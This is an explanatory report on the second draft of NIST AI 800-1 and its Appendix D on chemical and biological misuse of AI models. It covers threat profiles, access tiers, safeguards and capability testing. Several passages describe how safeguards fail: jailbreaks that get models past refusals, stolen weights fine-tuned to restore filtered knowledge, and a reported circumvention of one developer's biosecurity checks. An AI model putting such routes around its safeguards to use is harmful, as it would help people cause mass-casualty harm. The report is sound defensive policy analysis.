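# NIST AI 800-1, second draft: US guidance on chemical and biological misuse of AI models

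## What the second draft is and where it came from

NIST AI 800-1 is a set of voluntary US government guidelines on managing the risk that people will deliberately misuse large, general-purpose AI models to cause harm. It comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on their safety, produced the guidelines. AISI issued the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and took comments until 9 September. It issued the second draft under the same title on 15 January 2025, with comments due by 15 March. The additions included Appendix D, sixteen pages that apply the guidelines to chemical and biological weapons.

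### Legal basis and voluntary status

The first authority listed in the Federal Register's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1(a)(ii) of the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines that would enable AI developers to red-team their models, meaning to attack them in search of flaws. It also called for guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models. A National Security Memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024 then directed AISI itself to issue guidance on testing models and managing their risks. Only the second draft cites the memorandum, which postdates the first. Both drafts also cite the National AI Initiative Act, a statute that remained in force when President Trump revoked the order five days after the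 second draft appeared.

The guidelines don't bind companies. AISI added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence of the second draft, which in the first draft had referred only to "guidelines". States could still make the recommended practices compulsory. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, pointed out in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) that lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into statutes, including Colorado's AI law.

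### The basic terms

The U.S. AI Safety Institute took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the executive order. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order's first example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards against such uses.

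The size and training criteria are easy to check, but the performance criterion is not. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford estimated that developers had already released at least 180 self-supervised models of the required size. They thought few, if any, posed serious risks. They suggested that AISI list some models as likely to be covered, for instance any trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AISI did not change the definition.

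Misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm, where "risk" combines the probability of the harm with its magnitude. The term excludes accidents. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity research group, asked AISI in *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) either to include accidental misuse or to cover it in a separate document. The main text of the second draft still excludes it, though one sentence in Appendix D suggests that organisations may also consider unintentional harm by researchers with too little safety expertise.

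Marginal risk is the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces. If a model only repeats what people can find with a search engine or in a textbook, its marginal risk is small, even if the output looks alarming. Appendix D calls much the same thing the "counterfactual effect".

A threat profile describes one way a model could be misused. It has four elements: the malicious task, the actor or actors who might attempt it, how they could use the model for it, and how harm would follow. One capability can belong to several profiles, since a criminal group and a state might use it differently.

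A proxy model is a deployed model whose capabilities may resemble those of the model under assessment. Developers need proxies because, under the guidelines, they should start assessing a model before training it, when there is no model to test. They can look at how often people misused the proxy, how useful it was for harmful or dual-use work, and how well its safeguards worked.

### Seven objectives in four layers

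The main text of the second draft consists mostly of seven objectives for developers:

1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do, writes threat profiles, and estimates the likelihood and impact of each.
2. Plan to manage misuse risk. The developer matches each worrying capability to mitigations and fits the development schedule to the time and resources they need.
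3. Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary). Where safety depends on keeping the model confidential, the developer secures its weights, the numbers that define a trained model, against outsiders and insiders.
4. Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments. The developer tests relevant capabilities and has red teams try to get past the safeguards.
5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments. The developer puts safeguards in place, assesses the risk that remains, and changes or delays the release if that risk is too high.
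6. Monitor and respond to misuse. After release the developer watches for misuse, prepares incident responses, and gives outside researchers legal protection and rewards for reporting flaws.
7. Disclose misuse risk management practices. The developer publishes regular transparency reports and passes on verified reports of misuse.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute presents the objectives as a cycle to repeat over a model's life and warns that following them cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse the model.

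The draft has four layers, with objectives at the top. The second layer is twenty practices, which are suggested ways to meet the objectives. Each practice comes with recommendations and documentation. The recommendations give details that often determine whether the practice works, and the documentation gives examples of records that could show whether and how the developer carried it out. For example, Practice 1.3, under Objective 1, is to conduct risk assessments. One of its recommendations is to measure the model's marginal risk against a baseline of the tools that malicious actors already have. The matching documentation is a written risk assessment for every threat profile.

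Only the objectives are meant to be stable. A developer may replace any practice with another, in which case AISI suggests keeping similar records and documenting why the substitute works at least as well. This makes the guidelines adaptable to a young field, but two companies could both follow them in good faith and do rather different things.

### What changed after the first draft

NIST announced the second draft in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, reporting that more than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society had commented on the first. It listed five main updates: a clearer marginal-risk framework, attention to open models, material on the whole AI supply chain, an appendix on measurement, and two appendices on chemical-biological and cyber risk. NIST named no individual commenter, so any link between a request and a change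 has to be inferred by comparing the two texts.

The second draft's focus on marginal risk most clearly matches a request from the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development. The Alliance asked the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) to adopt marginal risk as its standard, as another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had done in a July 2024 report on models with publicly available weights. SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) pointed to the same report. In the first draft, AISI had already told developers to compare a model's help with the alternative resources available to a malicious actor. In the second draft, it named the concept and moved it into the statement of scope, so the whole document now applies only to marginal risk.

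The AI Alliance also objected to the focus on a model's first developer. It argued that summarising a restaurant's lunch options and summarising threats from a terrorist organisation are the same technical task but carry different risks, and that the company deploying the model is often better placed to deal with them. In July 2024 AISI had written that other parties were "not the focus of this document". Developers are still the main audience of the second draft, but a new Section 3 has suggestions for eight groups, from cloud providers and app stores to auditors, government agencies and the public. The AI Alliance later stated that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, and the texts support this on these two points.

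The sharpest complaints were about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Dean Ball (2024), in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, observed that the objective then titled "Manage the risks of model theft" assumed that weights would be kept secret, so publishing them would count as a failure. By his count, nine of the fourteen example safeguards were impossible for a developer of open models, and another seemed to advise against open release altogether. Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* made the broader point that the draft assumed a model under central control.

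AISI made modest changes in response. It replaced "theft" with "unauthorized access" and added "(if necessary)" to the objective's title, though the first draft had already limited the objective to cases where secrecy was needed to manage misuse risk. It also added a safeguard meant for open models, a feedback channel through which developers and hosting platforms can learn of misuse. It kept the warning that a developer can hardly take back published weights.

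The second draft also changed how a developer decides that a risk is too high. In the first draft, Practice 2.1 was to identify an unacceptable level of misuse risk, with a threshold for each threat profile. Schuett and colleagues argued that risk estimates were still too unreliable to determine whether to release a model. They preferred capability thresholds, where the developer decides in advance which mitigations a given level of capability requires, then tests the model against that level. In the second draft, Practice 2.1 is to map anticipated capabilities to appropriate mitigations. AISI dropped the risk thresholds but did not ask for capability thresholds in their place. It also did not adopt the same commenters' proposal for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) had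 called for more specific advice on risk thresholds, but the second draft is less specific about them than the first.

The second draft also softened the language about stopping, a change that NIST left off its list. In July 2024 AISI advised developers to "only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" and named cancellation as an option. The corresponding practice in January 2025 is to adopt "appropriate deployment strategies", and the options are to modify or delay. In the table of example safeguards, the last resort changed from not developing the model to delaying its development. These changes fit the industry comments, including SIIA's warning that people would read the objective on deployment as a demand to reduce the possibility of harm to zero. One firm passage remains under Objective 3, where AISI advises developers who rely on confidentiality to adjust or halt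 development if the risk of unauthorised access rises.

SIIA also asked AISI to give technical guidance on every practice and to label practices "aspirational" where no such guidance existed. AISI instead dropped the word from its description of an objective, which was "an aspirational outcome" in the first draft and is "a target outcome" in the second, though it added a footnote accepting that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science. The new Appendix C comes closest to the technical guidance SIIA wanted. It sorts tests by setting, grading method, how much the model does on its own, what conclusions the results support, and how closely the task resembles real misuse.

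The last additions, Appendices D and E, apply the general scheme to chemical-biological and cyber risk. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had asked for a section on biological AI models, which are specialised to work on biological data. Appendix D instead covers general-purpose models and excludes the specialised ones.

### Appendix D

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote Appendix D mainly for companies that develop or deploy foundation models and for the outside evaluators who work with them. It has three parts. Part D.1, on identifying risk, expands Objective 1 with kinds of actors, scenarios and barriers to misuse. Part D.2, on evaluating capabilities, is the longest and builds on Objective 4 and Appendix C. Part D.3, on managing and mitigating risk, draws on Objectives 2 and 5 and on the list of example safeguards. Each part ends with a short list of opportunities and challenges,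 and a table at the end of the appendix sorts chemical and biological tasks by the balance of their benefits and risks. The appendix discusses information security, monitoring after release and disclosure (Objectives 3, 6 and 7) only in passing.

The wording of Appendix D is noticeably weaker than that of the main text, where recommendations are mostly commands such as "identify", "compare" and "publish". In the appendix, organisations usually "can" do something, "may consider" it, or "typically" find it useful. "Should" is rare and appears mostly in advice on method, for example that experts should generally grade answers blind, and twice in reminders that tests should comply with the applicable regulations. AISI calls the contents "initial considerations", which is fair because the field was moving quickly and government agencies held much of the relevant information. But the weaker wording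 means that an outsider could hardly use the appendix to show that a developer had fallen short.

Appendix D also shows signs of haste. AISI acknowledges in its first footnote that some section numbers and cross-references may not match the main text, and some do not. Part D.3 cites Appendix B's list of safeguards by its July 2024 title and refers to an "Estimation of Marginal Risk process" in D.1, where no section has that name. AISI probably drafted the appendix alongside an earlier version of the guidelines and did not reconcile it with the published text. The errors have little effect on the substance, but a developer tracing a suggestion in Appendix D to a numbered practice has to check the reference first.

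## How developers are to assess the risk and choose safeguards

A full assessment under part D.1 takes a lot of work, and AISI does not expect one for every model. Detailed threat profiles are mainly for models that may extend what malicious actors can do with chemistry or biology. For a weaker model, a comparison with a proxy model is usually enough. Developers of the stronger models describe who might misuse the model and how, rank the resulting scenarios, and study the high-priority ones in detail. AISI suggests working with experts in science and security, and looking in particular at how a model might help less sophisticated actors.

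### Actors, scenarios and barriers

AISI separates states from everyone else. States often have teams of scientists, extensive resources, specialised facilities and strategic aims. Non-state actors usually lack some of these, and AISI offers three profiles of them:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to relevant facilities
- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a doctorate in a relevant field
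- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but little expertise and few resources

The developer can then rate each actor on scientific expertise, available time, ability to get materials, and skill with AI models. AI skill includes building tools around a model, getting past its safeguards, fine-tuning it (training it further) on private data, and perhaps stealing its weights. An actor could therefore be weak in biology but strong in AI, and a profile based only on scientific credentials would leave out that strength.

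The appendix has three high-level threat scenarios. In the first, an actor acquires or releases a known biological agent that spreads from person to person and could start an epidemic. In the second, an actor targets a crowded place or a large population with a known chemical or a biological agent that does not spread. In the third, an actor designs, acquires or releases an enhanced or entirely new agent. AISI intends these as starting points for more specific scenarios. In its comments on the second draft, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked AISI to also mention the revival of extinct pathogens, since populations would have no natural immunity to them.

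For each scenario, the developer considers which barriers the actor faces and whether the model lowers them. Technical barriers are scientific difficulties, including tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn in the lab and rarely write down. A model may lower these with detailed guidance and troubleshooting. Operational barriers are logistical: facilities, equipment, money, time, staff, and suppliers who screen their customers. A model can't provide a laboratory, but it may help someone plan around not having one. Motivational barriers include the perceived difficulty of the project, fear of being identified, and moral or international norms. AISI is concerned that a model could make a complex project look manageable and reduce the need for collaborators, who might refuse to take part or might expose the project. A test of factual knowledge would not detect these effects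 on motivation.

### Ranking the scenarios

Nobody can study every combination of actor, scenario and barrier, so AISI suggests choosing a representative set that covers different scales of harm and judging it on three factors.

Severity is the size of the harm if the actor succeeds. It covers illness and death, damage to animals, plants and the environment, harm to national or economic security, and wider social disruption. AISI gives particular weight to transmissible agents and to agents without reliable medical countermeasures. This partly meets a request from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which responded to the first draft by asking that developers evaluate pandemic-level risks before anything else.

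The counterfactual effect, or marginal risk, varies by actor. An actor who would probably succeed anyway, for instance through a professional laboratory or a legitimate supplier, gains little from a chatbot.

The last factor is how likely models are to become able to help actors overcome a given barrier during the assessment period. AISI expects this to vary a lot by type of barrier, with models more likely to help with laboratory protocols than with obtaining specialised equipment.

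AISI gives no formula for combining the factors. The choice of formula matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that ten expert groups and 1,000 novices each make one attempt, and that a model raises the chances of success for both the expert groups and the novices.

| Actors | Number able to try | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Added expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
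| Expert groups | 10 | 50% | 52% | 0.2 |
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| Novices, if one in ten gets past operational barriers | 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 |

In the first two rows, the novices matter more. Each novice is still very unlikely to succeed, but the model makes success ten times as likely, and there are many novices. If only a tenth of them can get the materials and facilities, their figure falls to 0.09 and the expert groups rank first. The expert groups rank first whenever fewer than about 22% of novices can get past these operational barriers. They would also rank first if a successful expert group did five times as much harm as a successful novice, even if all 1,000 novices could get past the barriers.

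A developer can test, at least roughly, how much its model improves people's performance. But the ranking in this example depends on how many people would attempt misuse and how many of them could get the materials, and the developer has no good way to find out either.

### What the government supplies, and what stays private

AISI expects the government to fill that gap. Government bodies can give developers suitable threat profiles, explain which technical and operational factors affect success, describe how new capabilities would change the position of different actors, and help judge how likely an attempt is. But this context only "may be available" to organisations that work with the relevant agencies, and the appendix doesn't name those agencies or explain how to ask for it. The arrangement also depends on the government keeping staff who can do the work.

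Developers can also draw on past incidents and structured expert judgement. AISI mentions the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. It recommends recording where the experts disagree, the main assumptions, and how the developer weighed the factors. Historical data on chemical and biological attacks is scarce, which AISI lists as a challenge, so much of the baseline will rest on opinion.

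Developers are to decide case by case what to publish. AISI suggests that it may be useful to publish the general framework, broad categories of actor, the ranking factors, the approach to quantifying risk, and how the developer chose its experts. Material that may need a smaller audience includes detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios, newly discovered pathways, and information about specific pathogens or routes to harm. This division is sensible for security, but outsiders might learn that a company ranked its scenarios by severity, counterfactual effect and likelihood without learning whether any of them was alarming. The main text leans further towards openness, since Practice 7.2 recommends sharing information about threat profiles with the public, except for sensitive details.

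### Seven kinds of task and three tiers of access

In Part D.3, the U.S. AI Safety Institute sorts capabilities into three use profiles according to their balance of legitimate and harmful uses, and suggests a tier of access for each. It assigns seven categories of task to these profiles in Table D.4, at the end of the appendix.

| Use profile | Task categories | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use: many legitimate applications, some potential for misuse | Scientific knowledge integration | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
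| High-impact dual-use: significant legitimate applications, serious potential for harm | Laboratory assistance; laboratory automation; agent acquisition or synthesis; design and computer testing of agents | Also proof of institutional affiliation, with enhanced monitoring and detection |
| Predominantly harmful: very limited legitimate applications | Weaponisation or dissemination; biosecurity circumvention | Highly restricted access, robust security and continuous monitoring |

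The table also lists benefits, risks and examples of measurable tasks for each category. Laboratory assistance, for instance, can reduce human error in ordinary research, but it can also reduce the expertise needed for a dangerous experiment. AISI sees no legitimate use for biosecurity circumvention except testing models and systems.

Four of the seven categories fall in the middle profile, and they include everyday work such as troubleshooting an experiment. Applied literally, the suggested tier would deny access to hobbyists and independent researchers without an institutional affiliation. AISI offers the tiers only as examples, so a developer could make finer distinctions. AISI also suggests that mapping capabilities onto the stages of a threat profile may be more useful than treating them as standalone tasks, because it would show at which stage a safeguard helps most. The appendix doesn't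 include an example of such a mapping.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted Appendix D to link mitigations to levels of risk or harm. The tiers partly do this by assigning stricter controls to more dangerous kinds of task. But the tier depends only on the category of task, so help in the laboratory falls in the same tier whether the feared outcome is a local poisoning or a pandemic. D.1 includes severity among its three ranking factors, but D.3 has no rule for applying the resulting ranking to the choice of safeguards, so the objection holds on this point.

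### The safeguards and their limits

For chemical and biological risk, AISI singles out four approaches from the example safeguards in Appendix B and expects developers to combine several.

A developer can leave certain material, such as data on viruses and toxins, out of the training data, and can train the model to refuse harmful requests. AISI acknowledges three limits. A model may perform well on a task without having seen the excluded material, because its abilities generalise across biology. Anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing data. Legitimate researchers may also lose help they need. The fine-tuning problem is worse for open models than AISI's wording suggests, because anyone can download their weights.

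Detecting and blocking attempted misuse matters most for tasks that are mostly harmful, because refusing those requests does little harm to legitimate users. These safeguards are vulnerable to jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. AISI recommends red-teaming against sophisticated jailbreaks, and in the main text it calls safeguards in general "often underdeveloped and brittle".

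Developers can limit access through the tiers described above. AISI thinks that user verification and basic restrictions on an API (a connection to a model that stays on the developer's servers) can manage many chemical and biological misuse risks by keeping out unsophisticated actors. The highest levels of security for model weights may be unnecessary unless the developer's assessment points to sophisticated, well-resourced adversaries. This is reasonable for the lone novice, but it relies on the checks working. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that people had circumvented its biosecurity-related safeguards, including some aimed at users in certain regions.

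The remaining approach is to work with the businesses an attacker would have to go through. Developers could help DNA synthesis companies improve their screening of orders, encourage suppliers of biological materials to check researchers' credentials more closely, and work with automated and contract laboratories to spot suspicious requests. AISI also mentions cryptographically signed certificates that would accompany an AI-generated design and record where it came from and what the user intended. These measures strengthen operational barriers, which a model is least able to remove. AISI lists no limitations for them, though they depend on companies the developer doesn't control.

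The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said the key question missing from D.3 is how a developer would know that its safeguards work. It recommended studies that measure how much each safeguard reduces risk. In an uplift study, for example, different groups of participants could use versions of the model with different levels of safeguarding.

The main text contains more on this than the objection implies. Practice 4.2 is to have red teams try to bypass the safeguards, and the first recommendation under Practice 5.1 is to establish evidence that safeguards are effective before relying on them. But Appendix D says only that developers "can" make evidence-based predictions about effectiveness, and that it is "useful" to document how safeguards will reduce risk. Red-teaming is also a narrower test, since it shows only whether a capable team can get through. The proposed study would measure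 how much harder the safeguard makes things for ordinary users with bad intentions, and it is this result that would change the numbers in the worked example above.

Developers can measure the effect of a safeguard in some cases. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) describes a test of ESM3, a large AI model of proteins. ESM3's developers compared versions trained with and without potentially concerning viral sequences. Leaving out the sequences made the model worse at predictions about viral proteins and did not unduly harm its performance on other proteins. This is direct evidence for data filtering, though in a specialised model rather than a chatbot. For general-purpose models, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, presents a tracker of how AI systems refuse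 biological requests. SecureBio found that scores changed from one day to the next, which is evidence that companies keep modifying their safeguards, so a single test before release may soon be out of date.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Even with perfect measurements, a developer would still need to know how much risk is too much, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) sets no numerical limit. Under D.3, developers combine safeguards to reach risk levels "acceptable to the organization". Under Practice 5.3 in the main text, the developer documents that the risks of a deployment were within its own risk tolerances. Under Practice 2.1, those tolerances may reflect legal obligations and can change over time, for instance if the expected benefits grow. AISI also suggests a margin of safety to allow for what attackers may learn after release. The margin should be larger for risks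 that are more severe or less certain, but AISI does not specify its size.

One argument for this restraint is that estimates of chemical and biological risk are so rough that a precise threshold could create false confidence. Commenters on the first draft made a similar point about risk thresholds. But most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people outside the company, so the company's own tolerance is a strange measure of acceptable risk.

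Developers have this kind of discretion even under binding law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate biological risks. But *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that companies have considerable freedom in how they evaluate and document those risks, which makes the results hard to compare. GovAI also found that trusted access programmes, which resemble AISI's upper tiers, receive less consistent attention than ordinary releases.

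### Accidents

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted much more on accidents than the one sentence in Appendix D. It argued that nearly all users have good intentions, so a significant share of the harm will probably be accidental. A model might, for example, give instructions for making something supposedly harmless that turns out to be toxic. In its comments on the first draft, the center had also argued that the executive order called for guidelines on safety, security and trustworthiness, and did not limit them to deliberate misuse.

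GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI is likely to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people attempting it, including hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories at the margins of normal safety rules. GovAI accepts that laboratory accidents usually have smaller consequences than misuse, but accidents are far more frequent.

The main text openly limits the document to deliberate misuse, which is a defensible choice but affects the safeguards. Identity checks and proof of affiliation sort users by intent and legitimacy, but a verified scientist can still make a mistake. Managing accidents would require other measures, such as safety warnings in the model's answers, and D.3 does not mention any.

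### Biological AI models

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security mainly objected to the guidelines' scope. It thought that they still centered on large language models, even with Appendix D. AISI refers repeatedly to novel agents, and Table D.4 includes a category for designing agents and testing them by computer. Johns Hopkins considered biological AI models the most likely source of such capabilities, but a footnote to that row of the table puts those models out of scope.

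AISI's stated reason is mostly about measurement. It calls specialised chemical and biological models important potential sources of risk, but D.2 concentrates on models as assistants, especially in the laboratory, and evaluating specialised models usually requires other methods. The reason has some merit, because even an expert may be unable to tell from a protein or DNA sequence whether it is dangerous, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security itself explained in 2024. Finding out could require a hazardous experiment, and a successful red team might create dangerous knowledge that nobody had before. The reason is weaker for D.1 and D.3, because their actor profiles, barriers and tiers of access would need only fairly small changes to cover specialised models. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) later proposed tiered access for these models, based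 on the tool's risk level and checks on the user's legitimacy.

The definition of a dual-use foundation model is another obstacle, and it is disputed. AISI noted that smaller models for a single domain can also be misused, but some biological models are no longer small. The largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters, and its developers trained it by self-supervision on data from 2.78 billion proteins. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that ESM3 therefore meets the definition. Whether it does depends on what counts as a "wide range of contexts". Johns Hopkins compared breadth within biology to a chatbot's breadth within language, while AISI evidently had general-purpose systems in mind. Johns Hopkins conceded that it was unclear how much such models increase misuse risk, because no public study had measured it.

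The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a public-private partnership of researchers, was less critical. EBRC (2025) supported the framework as written but warned that the models posing the largest threat might fall outside the definition. It also wanted a parallel effort with the scientific community.

NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a request for information published on 4 October, covered models that can help to analyse, predict or generate novel chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. Its examples included protein design tools and autonomous experimental platforms. It asked about assessing the models' capabilities and risks, mitigating misuse, interactions between models, effects on existing biosecurity measures, and priorities for future work. Comments closed on 3 December, six weeks before the second draft appeared.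 NIST said the answers "may inform" AISI's approach to biosecurity.

In its answer to the request, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed closer scrutiny for three groups of biological models: those whose developers claim capabilities of concern, those trained on highly sensitive biological data, and those trained with more than 10²³ computing operations. It advised dropping "novel" from the definition because it is hard to establish whether an output is new. In March 2025 it still wanted NIST AI 800-1 to cover the largest biological models and to cross-reference any separate guidance that came out of the request.

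Appendix D excludes specialised biological and chemical models, but Table D.4 lists two tasks in which general-purpose models involve them, namely directing a person's use of such models and using them directly. A chatbot that operates a protein design tool is therefore within the scope of Appendix D, while the tool is not. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, covers AI agents that can plan and carry out complex workflows with such tools. If the agent supplies the expertise that a novice lacks, the risk depends on the agent and the tool together, and a developer who assesses only the chatbot could underestimate it.

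## How a model's capabilities are to be tested

In part D.2, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) explains how to test whether a general-purpose model would be a useful assistant for chemical or biological work, especially in the laboratory. It describes four kinds of test, ranging from questions that software can mark in minutes to laboratory studies that take human participants weeks. Under Practice 4.1 in the main text, a developer can start with cheap tests that might show the model lacks a dangerous capability, and move to more precise ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Testers should try to get the model's best performance by changing prompts, adding software tools or fine-tuning it, because attackers may do the same.

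### Four kinds of test

An automated benchmark is a standard set of questions and answers, usually hundreds or thousands of them. It covers a wide range of material, and developers can run it on every version of a model. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, but a model can sometimes eliminate the implausible options without knowing the answer. AISI therefore recommends plausible wrong answers and small trials that compare the multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions. The format can affect scores a lot. *LABBench2* (2026) revised an older biology benchmark to use open-ended answers and more realistic contexts, and accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model. Because both changes were made together, guessing explains only part of the drop.

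An assistant task requires the model to give guidance that someone could act on, from a short technical answer to a complete procedure. Graders use a rubric that covers accuracy, completeness and feasibility, often with partial credit. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but graders are still scoring only text, and instructions that look right to an expert may fail in the laboratory. AISI therefore suggests checking experts' scores against real success rates where possible. Grading long answers is also slow. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried using a model as the grader in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study.

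In an expert assessment, specialists such as virologists grade the model's answers or question it freely, as a malicious user might. They may find a problem that nobody had thought to write a question about. But different experts may judge differently, so AISI recommends a structured format and consistent criteria. Experts also know what to ask and can spot mistakes, so they may get more out of a model than a novice would.

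An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without a model's help. Some studies use computer-based tasks, some have participants plan a whole operation without any physical work, and some take place in a laboratory. AISI considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert assessment because they measure what people can do. But they can miss a real effect if they have too few participants or the participants use the model badly.

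The scores mean little without a human comparison, so AISI wants expert baselines from people who have good incentives and their usual tools. Models should have suitable tools too. In joint pilot tests by the US and UK AI safety institutes, models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run code and use bioinformatics software. *LabOPBench* (2026), a benchmark of chemistry laboratory decisions, found that scores also depended on images, falling by 12.9 to 24.0 percentage points when the correct images were swapped for mismatched ones.

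### How close a test is to real misuse

AISI distinguishes five ways in which a test task can relate to the misuse it stands in for.

| Relation to misuse | Example | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | Essentially the same task as the misuse | Direct evidence, but the test itself may be dangerous |
| Safe proxy | Making a harmless agent with similar technical properties | Nearly direct evidence, if the skills really are the same |
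| Critical subtask | One especially difficult step | Failure suggests that the whole task would fail; success leaves the other steps open |
| Similar capabilities | Ordinary use of the model in biology laboratories | Depends on how similar the skills are |
| Simpler than misuse | General science questions | Failure is reassuring; success says little |

A test that uses a task simpler than actual misuse can show only that a model is unable to assist misuse, and only if the model fails the task. By January 2025 the leading models often matched human experts on such tasks, so AISI judged that these tests were often of limited use. It made an exception for tasks that involve designing chemical or biological agents and testing them by computer, presumably because models could still fail those tasks.

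This judgement has held up well, and the problem has spread to harder tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly reached the top of all publicly described benchmarks, including some designed to measure practical laboratory skills. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. They found that many tasks no longer provided useful information, and that recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real risks.

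Some newer tests still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) has 149 tasks based on changes that scientists made to published procedures during real experiments. The best of nine models scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. On a 100-question chemistry subset of *LabOPBench*, the best model scored 43.7%, compared with 31.0% for undergraduates and 45.9% for participants with PhDs. These tests are good for ranking models, but their scores do not measure how much a model would help an attacker.

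AISI says close-match laboratory work is typically the most reliable evidence, but that for dangerous agents, organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe proxies instead. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought this much too weak. It wanted AISI to recommend outright that developers not run close-match tests on the synthesis of dangerous, transmissible agents, because the work could cause an accident or leave behind a roadmap for misuse. It also feared that developers might feel pressured to do dangerous experiments to confirm their red teams' findings.

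Johns Hopkins had a strong case. A developer who reads that tests are most reliable when they closely match the dangerous work has a reason to attempt that work, and a harmless substitute can test most of the same skills.

### Designing an uplift study

Participants should resemble the actors in the threat profile. AISI suggests testing their skills beforehand instead of relying on what they report, and giving them time to learn to use the model. A control group does the same work without the model, and AISI suggests preventing the groups from sharing information. To test whether novices reach expert level, the study also needs a group of experts.

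The time allowed should match what an attacker would have or, in comparisons with experts, what an expert would reasonably need. A study that allows only hours for work that would take weeks should also shrink the task. Laboratory studies should allow several attempts, since people often improve a lot after their first failures. Besides success, researchers can measure speed, confidence and motivation, and they can study small teams as well as individuals.

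AISI also recommends looking closely at the best performers, because a few very capable people could be dangerous even if average performance barely improves. This is sensible but easy to get wrong in a small study, where the best performer in the group using the model may already have been good at laboratory work. Comparing the top performers in both groups, taking into account their results on the preliminary skill test, reduces that problem.

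The sample should be large enough to rule out a worrying effect, but AISI doesn't give a number or define a worrying effect. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For success rates of 5% and 10%, the bracketed term is 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is 7.84 × 55, or about 430.

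| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | about 10,600 |

The last row uses the invented figures for novices from the earlier example of ranking scenarios. No laboratory could run a study that large, and even the 860-person study for the 5% and 10% case would be a huge undertaking. Laboratory studies can therefore detect large effects on moderately difficult tasks, but not small changes in the chance of a rare success. Researchers can partly get around this by measuring individual steps, where more people succeed, but they then have to argue that the results for the steps apply to the whole task. A finding of "no significant difference" also gives little reassurance unless the margin of error excludes effects that would matter.

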